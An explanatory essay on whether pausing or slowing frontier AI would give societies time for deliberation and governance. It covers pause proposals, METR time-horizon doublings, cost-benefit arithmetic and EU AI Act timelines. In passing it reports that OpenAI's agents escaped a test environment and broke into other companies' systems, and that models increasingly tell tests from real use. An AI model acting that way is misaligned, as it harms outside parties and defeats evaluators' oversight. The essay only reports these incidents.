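# Does Extra Time Produce Democratic Deliberation and Governance Capacity for Advanced AI?

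## The argument that societies need time to decide about advanced AI

The argument that societies need time to decide about advanced AI is one of several for pausing or slowing the development of the most capable AI systems. Its proponents hold that the public should decide what happens with a technology of such large consequences, but that public decisions take years and AI companies will have settled most of the questions before any legislature considers them. They argue that slowing the companies would let citizens and governments catch up. A related argument is that researchers need time to learn how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, a problem known as alignment. The same people often make both arguments, but the alignment argument needs evidence about how well laboratories would use the extra time, while the argument about public decisions needs evidence about parliaments,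 agencies and voters.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. In March 2023 the most capable was OpenAI's GPT-4, which later models have since surpassed.

A pause is a halt to the training or release of AI systems above a stated level. Some proposals fix its length. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories, including Elon Musk, asked for an immediate halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Other proposals would end the pause only when certain conditions are met. In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that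 the work could proceed safely. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety reported on it.

A slowdown reduces the rate of AI progress without halting it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a very small one in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Anthropic was offering to slow to 85 km/h, when the driver needs to stop.

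Democratic deliberation is an informed exchange of reasons among citizens or their representatives that can affect a binding decision. Legislators deliberate when they hear witnesses on an AI bill, argue over amendments and then vote. Answering an opinion poll is not deliberation, because respondents need not hear or weigh anyone's reasons.

Governance capacity is the expertise, access, legal authority and resources a government needs to make and enforce AI rules. The Federal Aviation Administration gives the United States comparable capacity for aircraft. Its staff can judge whether a design is safe and keep an unsafe one out of service.

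### Five premises

Proponents rarely set the whole argument out in order. Assembled from what they write, it runs as follows:

1. The public should decide on advanced AI, through institutions that answer to it.
2. Such decisions take time, and nobody can compress that time very much.
3. AI now moves faster than these institutions do.
4. A pause or slowdown would add time.
5. Societies would use the added time to deliberate and to build governance capacity.

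The conclusion is that a pause or slowdown would leave the public better able to decide on advanced AI.

Some people inside the AI companies also think the public should decide. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about preparing to slow AI development. The newsletter writer thezvi collected statements from the signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that democratic processes, rather than individual laboratories, should settle the pace of progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that he found it "very strange that this technology is being built by a private company". Neither man dwells on the difficulty that a pause is itself a large decision about advanced AI,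 which somebody has to make before the deliberation it is meant to allow.

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), gives the fullest statement of the claim that public decisions are hard to speed up. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They concede that alignment research may depend on having more capable models to study, in which case slowing AI would also slow safety work. But they argue that many of the dangers have no purely technical remedy. Better machine learning will not by itself keep AGI away from people who would misuse it, produce an agreement between the United States and China that removes the losing side's motive for a preventive war, or stop competing firms from gradually handing power to AI systems. These problems call for social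 responses, and "many social processes are slow and cannot be sped up arbitrarily". Legislation ought to rest on wide deliberation among politicians and the public, and institutions and cultures need time to adjust. Racing also rewards secrecy, and people cannot deliberate about what companies and governments hide from them.

The passage is brief and contains no estimate of how long any of this takes. The word "arbitrarily" also makes the claim modest, since a process that can't be sped up without limit might still go twice as fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves accept evidence that language models can help people deliberate. They establish that the process takes some minimum amount of time, but not how much.

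The best-known recent statement of the mismatch in speed between AI and government is Amodei's. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compared American politics to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He wrote that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses", his image for a data centre full of systems with exceptional intellects. He put the policy response at least a year behind the technology. But he saw slowness as partly justified, because governments hold grave powers and should not use them in haste.

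In the same essay, Amodei invoked the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that a law written then could have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. So legislators were late partly because legislatures are slow and partly because they had little evidence. Extra months are probably worth less to a deliberating public before the evidence arrives than after.

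In June, Amodei proposed speeding politics up. He wanted mandatory third-party testing of powerful models and a government power to block unsafe ones, modelled on aviation, and he hoped that a broad coalition would get such policies adopted much faster than usual. The essay's reference to policy "buying us time" concerns the labour market, where slower job losses would give people a chance to work out how to find meaning in a changed economy. Faster politics could also close the gap with AI development, so the argument for a pause needs some reason to think that faster institutions would not be enough.

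A separate question is whether anyone can slow AI development at all. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) disputed the belief that technology advances regardless of what people want. She counted as slowing AI reducing the speed of progress in general, moving effort from riskier to safer work, and halting categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified foods, geoengineering and human cloning, and concluded that such deliberate slowing is "commonplace". Her list is good evidence against inevitability, but none of the technologies on it had the leading companies of two rival powers investing in it as heavily as they could.

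"Pacing the Frontier" was more cautious about present means, stating that the world today "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". If this is right, slowing AI requires governance capacity that the slowdown is supposed to provide time to build. This does not defeat the argument, because limiting a handful of companies requires narrower means than governing AI in general. But some of that capacity would still have to be built while AI development continued at full speed. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes even this. It claims that the American government could already require American companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation, although preparation would help.

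### From having time to using it

If the first four premises are true, AI would take longer to reach a given level of capability, but they don't establish what anyone would do with the extra time. A legislature could spend it on other business, an agency could go without staff or money, and companies could use it to lobby. The public ends up better able to decide only if people use the time for deciding, so the conclusion depends on the fifth premise, which proponents seldom argue for.

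Grace wrote of slowing technologies "to give time for even probably-excessive caution", and her cases are evidence that restraint happens and can last. They mostly don't cover how anyone used the time gained. One exception is her mention of the early genetic engineers, who organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments and then adopted research guidelines.

According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" opened with 1,134 names, and OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed it. It says that companies, governments and the wider public may need "the option to buy time" so that they can deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. The signatories asked for American support for an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. Dean Ball of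 OpenAI signed while saying that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. At a few sentences, the letter is too short for a work plan, and it does not say who would strengthen oversight or how. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter far too soft, wrote that oversight might sound nice but asked how it solves the problem.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a different use for extra time. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Altman then said on a podcast that developers may have to slow down to give "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This hardening is a form of adaptation, such as banks patching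 their software or hospitals rehearsing for attacks, and it can happen without the public making any decision about AI.

Amodei (2026) came closest to facing the difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he recalled that he had always responded to the proposals of 2023 by asking, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He considered current models different, and now believed that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided "we used that time to advance alignment". He could say how the time would be used for this because the companies have the researchers and the models to study. He also wrote that society must have a say in how the technology is used, and he welcomed the time that pacing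 would bring for "the necessary public deliberations". However, the fifth premise is about deliberation itself, which extra time does not guarantee.

Elected lawmakers have joined the call too. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety urged the companies to work together and described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They identified "solving problems of alignment and safety" as the unfinished work. Although these lawmakers are among the people who would have to deliberate, they addressed their appeal to the laboratories.

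*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) offers a more definite plan for using the time. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. However, the plan relies on diplomacy between governments, which could proceed without public participation.

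### Three readings of the claim

"Societies need time" can mean that more time is necessary for any adequate public decision on advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for something like this when they write that social responses "require time and transparency". The claim would be doubtful if legislatures or citizens had reached well-informed decisions on fast-moving technology at short notice. Even if it is true, a pause could achieve nothing, because it removes only one obstacle and others may remain.

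In a stronger version of the argument, time is sufficient, and deliberation and governance capacity will follow once the pressure eases. Hardly anyone would defend this if asked directly, but people assume it when they argue for a pause solely because democracy is slow, without explaining who will do what during the pause. One case in which a government gained a long period of extra time and wasted it would be a counterexample.

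The remaining possibility is that time helps when other conditions hold. Wolfe argued in July 2026 that democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack the information to make them, so he wanted stronger transparency rules to come first. Other conditions might be an institution with the duty to decide, money to hire people who understand the systems, or a deadline for action. This is the most plausible reading but the hardest to use, because it gives no general answer on whether to slow down. Supporters of a pause have to show that the conditions hold in a particular country or would develop during the pause, and opponents can accept this reading but argue that the conditions are missing.

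### The case against slowing

Much of the opposition to this argument concerns China. Fortune (2026) described a long-held belief that a pause would give China the advantage in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the reasoning before they criticize it. It assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a strategic advantage decisive enough to dominate every rival, that a nation's security depends on who that is, and that other powers are racing or will race. They then assign illustrative payoffs. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing therefore gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, and a country that stopped to deliberate while its rival raced would get 0.

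The payoffs from building advanced AI depend heavily on how dangerous it is. Grace worked through a game in which a side spends one unit to build and, if it builds alone, takes ten from the other side. She then added an even chance that any building destroys everything, in which case each side loses ten. A lone builder now expects to lose 1 and the side that abstained to lose 10; if both build, each expects to lose 6; if neither does, nobody loses anything. Each side does best by copying the other, and mutual restraint becomes stable. With a very low chance of disaster, the ordinary arms race returns. Grace says she made up the parameters, but the exercise shows that the underlying disagreement is about the probability of catastrophe and whether a rival's choice can be influenced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it can be, and they doubt that a narrow lead would bring dominance, since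 competitors can steal models or sabotage data centres.

The American and Chinese governments, whose consent matters most, did not welcome Amodei's September proposal. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei wants to slow AI development but opposes stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, his objection is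 about China and a verified treaty would meet it; otherwise, his objection must rest on the other two reasons.

The benefits of advanced AI are a serious reason not to delay it. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and the losses from delay would fall on people in that position. Someone can accept all five premises, including the one about using the time well, and still judge those losses too great. The objection is stronger against longer pauses and strongest against proposals with no end date.

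Distrust of regulators bears directly on the fifth premise. Grace recorded the worry that officials do not understand advanced AI and so cannot regulate it effectively, with or without extra time. In his June essay, Amodei drew on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety rules to warn that a rigid list of requirements can easily direct 95% of the compliance effort to things that matter very little and miss some of the biggest risks altogether; a company can revise such a list much more easily than a legislature can revise a statute. Critics of the July letter suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own advantage, and The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in the charge. On this view, extra time might only produce more bad rules.

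The US government's actions in the summer of 2026 gave the sceptics evidence. Fortune reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models "with few rules or transparency". Two of Anthropic's models went offline for several weeks under export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. The executive branch showed that it could move about as fast as the companies, but it did so without the public deliberation that advocates of more time want to protect.

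## How extra time is measured and when it has value

The value of an extra year to a parliament depends on how much AI advances during that year. Deliberation takes calendar time, since hearings take weeks and hiring takes months however fast AI is moving. Time can also be measured in AI progress, for example in doublings of the length of task a model can complete. This measure determines how quickly a committee's findings go out of date. If a pause freezes frontier capabilities, months pass without any AI progress. During a slowdown, AI still progresses, but less each month.

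The two measures can also diverge without any policy. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports a wider range of 1.3 to 3 and adds that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about how much of the speed-up came from AI itself. If the central estimate is right, Anthropic's models changed about twice as much during a twelve-month inquiry that began in October 2025 as they would have during one that began a year earlier.

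### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The pacing problem is that technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes how incremental laws, which take several years to enact, have difficulty keeping up with innovation.

Collingridge's dilemma, which Amodei invoked to explain why lawmakers were late, is about information as well as speed. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can control a technology early on but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that later "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why it is so hard to gain the information without losing control. People find out what a new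 capability does when companies build it into products and people and institutions rearrange their behaviour around it, but this process also creates customers, investors and employees who will resist changing the technology.

A pause on more powerful models delays this entrenchment, because ministries and banks can't come to depend on a system that nobody has released. But people keep adopting the models already on sale, which at least 700 million people were using every week according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The pause therefore protects society's freedom to choose, but only for the next generation of systems.

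The pause also delays the knowledge that comes from use. More is lost if it stops training than if it stops release, because testers can still study a finished model that hasn't been released. But people would keep learning from existing systems during a pause. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives nuclear power and civil aviation as examples of complex systems that operators came to understand better by running stable designs for a long time. AI developers have rarely left a frontier model in place long enough to learn from it in this way. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a single model, and its list of recent models without a measurement has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A freeze would give testers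 a chance to catch up with existing models, but it would teach them much less about dangers that appear only in stronger ones.

The dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have managed many new technologies well, either because the harm came through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, or because the risk was concentrated in a few places under competent operators. It lists AI among the hard cases, as a loosely bounded collection of capabilities whose effects depend on how people use them. Frontier AI arguably has features of both the easy and the hard cases. A handful of companies train the models, which makes training relatively easy to halt, but much of what the public would want to deliberate about, such as jobs or political influence, arises from widespread use, whose effects take time to understand.

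Collingridge proposed other remedies besides acting early. Genus and Stirling recall that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer choices they could later correct, and manage entrenchment deliberately. None of these requires halting development. A government could, for example, refuse to let its tax office depend on one company's model. If it used a pause to make such arrangements, some of the control it gained would last after development resumed.

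Amodei worries about laws written too early. The opposite worry is that waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed, and Bengio and colleagues call the choice between these risks the "evidence dilemma". Freezing the frontier makes waiting safer because the exposure from new capabilities stops growing while researchers collect evidence, although criminals can still find new uses for old models.

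### Counting a law in doublings

Expressing the time a law takes in terms of AI progress requires a unit of progress, and the usual one is METR's 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The model's horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works unattended for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they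 complete.

In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (a little over four months) on the new set, compared with 165 days on the old one (METR, 2026).

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a law that takes *L* months spans *L*/*d* doublings. The EU's AI Act took about 39 months from proposal to entry into force. For a law of that length:

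| Months per doubling (*d*) | Doublings in 39 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.8 | about 860 times |
| 7 | 5.6 | about 48 times |
| 19.5 | 2 | 4 times |

Suppose that when the proposal appears, the best model can complete tasks that take a person one hour. At the seven-month rate, it can complete 48-hour tasks, a little over a working week, by the time the law enters into force. At the four-month rate, it can complete tasks that take a person about five months of full-time work. To allow only two doublings in that time, a speed limit would have to stretch the doubling time *d* to 19.5 months, making progress about five times slower than the four-month rate. Legislators could also limit progress to two doublings at the four-month rate by finishing in eight months.

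A short freeze makes little difference here. At the four-month doubling rate, a six-month pause like the one proposed in 2023 removes 1.5 doublings and leaves more than eight. To leave only two, the freeze would have to cover 31 of the 39 months. These figures assume that progress resumes at its old rate, but laboratories that collected chips and research ideas during the freeze might progress faster afterward and recover some of the lost doublings.

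The table is an illustration rather than a forecast, since a law doesn't expire after a fixed number of doublings. The EU tried to write the AI Act in terms broad enough to outlast particular technologies, and a general duty to test dangerous models might hold up better after ten doublings than a detailed list of those models does after one. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European AI experts in 2024 and found a consensus that whether rules stay useful depends mainly on implementation and enforcement, and less on their scope or technical detail. The panel was small and included hardly anyone from industry, but if it was right, doublings during drafting matter less than whether an agency can keep up afterwards.

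METR warns that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it was using in spring 2026. Its update that November added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks require judgment. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

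One doubling also isn't necessarily as large as another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, letting difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do. On his view, a benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

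In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *L*/*d* uses the doubling time and not the horizons, so it relies on the more robust of the two estimates.

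A reliable measurement of test results can still be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI data showing that the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He uses little if any data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. If Naam is right about messy work in general, legislators concerned with employment have more time than the table suggests, but those concerned with hacking may not, because a break-in has a clear, checkable result, as METR's tasks do.

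### When waiting pays

Suppose a delay lasts *m* months and costs *c* a month, in medicines that arrive late, income forgone or ground lost to a rival. Let *G* be the gain from a better public decision on AI, and *q* the chance that the delay leads to one. Considered only as a way of improving the decision, the delay pays only if

*q* × *G* > *c* × *m*

If the legislature would have made the same good decision anyway, the delay adds nothing to *q*. The condition also leaves out any progress alignment researchers make during the delay, which might justify a pause even if no citizen deliberated.

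In a hypothetical example, the better decision is worth 100 units and each month of delay loses 2, so a twelve-month delay loses 24 and is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.24. One country might use the delay to hire testers, give an agency the power to inspect laboratories, hold hearings and set a date for a vote, while another might announce the pause and return to its usual business.

| Length of delay | Cost | *q* if the country does the work | Net value | *q* if it does not | Net value |
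|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 0.20 | +8 | 0.03 | −9 |
| 12 months | 24 | 0.40 | +16 | 0.05 | −19 |
| 24 months | 48 | 0.50 | +2 | 0.06 | −42 |
| 36 months | 72 | 0.52 | −20 | 0.06 | −66 |

The idle country has a net loss at every length of delay, and the loss grows the longer it waits. Of these four options, stopping after a year is best for the active country. Its two-year delay still barely passes the test, but the second year adds only 10 units to *q* × *G* and 24 to *c*. The total can stay positive long after further delay has started to reduce it, so a country already in a pause should ask whether another month will raise *q* × *G* by more than it raises *c*.

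I made *q* level off because deliberation probably does. Early hearings can settle factual questions for which evidence already exists. After that, people may still disagree about values, which more hearings won't necessarily resolve, or know too little about systems that the freeze has kept anyone from building. *q* may also never rise much. The experts Ojanen and colleagues surveyed thought greater citizen participation in AI governance was desirable but less likely to happen, which is a reason not to assume that citizens will participate more just because there is time.

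Someone who thinks a bad decision could cause human extinction would set *G* far above 100. With *G* at 10,000, even the idle country's six months are worth having. But delay can also make a decision worse, for instance by giving lobbyists more time to influence it, and a larger *G* increases the expected harm from that just as much. So *q* has to be the chance that delay improves the decision minus the chance that it worsens it (assuming equal stakes on each side), and high stakes strengthen the case for waiting only when *q* is positive.

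### What the years since 2023 can show

AI developers never stopped in the more than three and a half years since the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. Governments had plenty of calendar time, but capabilities kept advancing, so the period is a poor natural experiment on what governments would do with time gained by a pause. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, and by May 2026 METR was adding a model to its chart with the warning about values above 16 hours, a threshold nearly eight doublings above GPT-4's horizon.

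Because AI kept advancing while this record was made, the record could understate what a pause would achieve. Officials who studied one generation of models often had to start again with the next, whereas under a freeze the evidence they gathered in the first month would mostly still hold in the twelfth. A country able to agree on a pause would also have shown more political will about AI than most countries have shown since 2023. But the record could also overstate what a pause would achieve, because new capabilities and alarming incidents kept AI on legislators' agendas, and without AI advances they might turn to other issues. I don't know which bias is larger.

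The record is better evidence about work that doesn't depend on how capable the latest model is. Governments can fund an inspectorate, recruit engineers, give an agency the right to demand documents or convene a citizens' assembly while AI is advancing, and further advances don't undo any of it. If a government had years to do this work and never began, the speed of AI is a weak excuse, and there is little reason to expect that a pause would have made it start. A pause would have removed the real obstacle for officials who began in earnest but were overtaken by new models before they finished.

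## How long AI laws take to make and apply

The European Union's AI Act will take more than seven years to go from proposal to full application. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it entered into force 39 months later, and its last provisions will apply 48 months after that, in August 2028. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI can change before lawmakers finish, so it is hard to design rules that will still fit. Whether that is a reason to slow AI down depends partly on how lawmakers used the time, since a year of hearings and amendments does more for the public than a year spent waiting for a signature.

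### From proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws. In 2020 it spent about four months consulting the public on a white paper about AI and received 1,215 replies from citizens, companies, universities and campaign groups. The law it proposed on 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, impose strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as ranking job applicants, and leave most AI alone. It contained almost nothing on general-purpose models, which few people outside the field had used at the time.

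Two bodies then had to agree on a text. Officials in the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, took more than 19 months to settle a common position. The European Parliament took almost 26. Its committees argued until December 2021 about which of them should lead, a dispute that had little to do with AI. Members then proposed more than 3,000 amendments, and in June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28.

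OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the Commission's proposal, and lawmakers had to fit a new kind of product into a law organised around uses. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) lists a chapter on general-purpose models among the changes that the Council and Parliament made to the Commission's text. The Council had left most of the details of the rules for these models for later, and Parliament wrote a fuller set of duties in the spring of 2023. Negotiators from both bodies and the Commission then met between June and December in closed sessions known as trilogues. In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on the largest models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The negotiators settled the matter in a final session held over three days and ending on 8 December 2023.

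The rules that matter most for frontier AI therefore mostly took shape in less than a year, and the hardest bargaining over them took place in private. An expert whom Ojanen and colleagues surveyed said that the Act took several years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed and premature. Both descriptions are fair if lawmakers spent those years on rules for hiring software and medical devices and then rushed the rules for models like GPT-4.

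Almost eight more months passed between the political deal and the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024. Lawyers checked the text, translators prepared it in the EU's 24 official languages, and Parliament and the Council held their final votes. Nobody reopened the main decisions, so these months added no deliberation. The delay is hard to avoid, though, because the EU must publish its laws in all of those languages.

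Rapid progress in AI may have weakened one of the Act's rules soon after it entered into force. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra testing and reporting duties, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Six weeks after the Act entered into force, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reached better answers by computing for longer before it replied. Bengio and colleagues warn that this technique may undermine thresholds based on training, because developers can now make a model more capable without training it for longer. Lawmakers had allowed for such changes by giving the Commission the power to change the threshold without a new law, which limits the damage.

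### What happened after the vote

The Act's provisions apply in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules took effect in August 2026, when the Commission also gained the power to fine those developers. Lawmakers originally set August 2026 for the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products, such as lifts and toys, that other safety laws already cover.

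Companies and governments needed the interval to prepare, and much of that work was writing harmonised standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to have, for example, adequate risk management and human oversight, but "adequate" is too vague for an engineer to build to. Harmonised standards give the technical details. A company that follows one is presumed to have met the corresponding legal duty, so regulators who disagree have to show why.

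The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023, seven months before the political deal. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. They also missed the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, in October 2026, when the others were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by then. It pointed developers to a code of practice instead, which independent experts had drafted with around 1,000 participants, but following the code does not bring the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard does.

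Standards committees draw heavily on industry experts, and their decisions will determine much of what the Act means in practice. Yet few citizens know that these committees exist. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in this work. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In the second round of the Ojanen survey, 80% of the experts disagreed that EU policy should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. Almost none of the panel came from industry,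 which probably inflates the figure. Some panel members saw standards work as a good place to involve citizens.

National governments were also late. Each had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, but early in 2026 several still had none, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* reports that officials wanted more time to make the guidance legally certain. They issued a draft in May 2026 and took comments on it for five weeks.

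Governments could have done much of this delayed work while AI advanced, and new models caused none of the delay. Naming a market regulator takes a decision and a budget. The standards cover matters such as record-keeping and quality management, which depend little on how advanced the latest models are.

### The Digital Omnibus as a test of added time

On 19 November 2025, with the standards unfinished, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have begun. It delayed duties on stand-alone systems, such as tools for recruitment, credit scoring or border control, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and duties on AI inside regulated products by 12 months to 2 August 2028. The dates for duties on developers of general-purpose models did not change.

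The Omnibus delayed a law while AI development continued, which is nearly the reverse of a pause. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows sixteenfold over the 16 months that lawmakers added for stand-alone systems. The Omnibus still tests the assumption that people who receive more time will use it for the purpose they stated. Conditions were favourable, because the work was well defined, specific organisations were responsible for it, and a binding law depended on the result.

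In the second recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers justified the delay mainly on the grounds that standards and national arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is true, and small companies in particular would have struggled to prove that they met requirements nobody had yet spelled out. But these delays don't explain the whole package. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), an analysis for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that its proposals could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. The later dates accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. More than half of the total, €222.75 million, came from removing companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand the AI they use, which companies could have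 done without the missing standards.

Critics concluded that the late standards had created an opening for deregulation. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the proposal should not have existed in this form. Lawmakers had spent years negotiating the Act, and the high-risk duties hadn't started to apply, so nobody could know from experience whether they worked. In a briefing, the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) blamed pressure from technology companies and diplomats. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, accused the Commission of weakening protections under the guise of technical simplification.

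The final law supports them only in part. It softened the training duty, so companies must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff but no longer have to ensure it. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which takes some products out of the high-risk category. However, it gave the Commission's AI Office wider supervisory powers, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban was not on Niestadt's list of the Commission's main proposals. Parliament and the Council added it while they were considering the bill, and companies had to comply from 2 December 2026.

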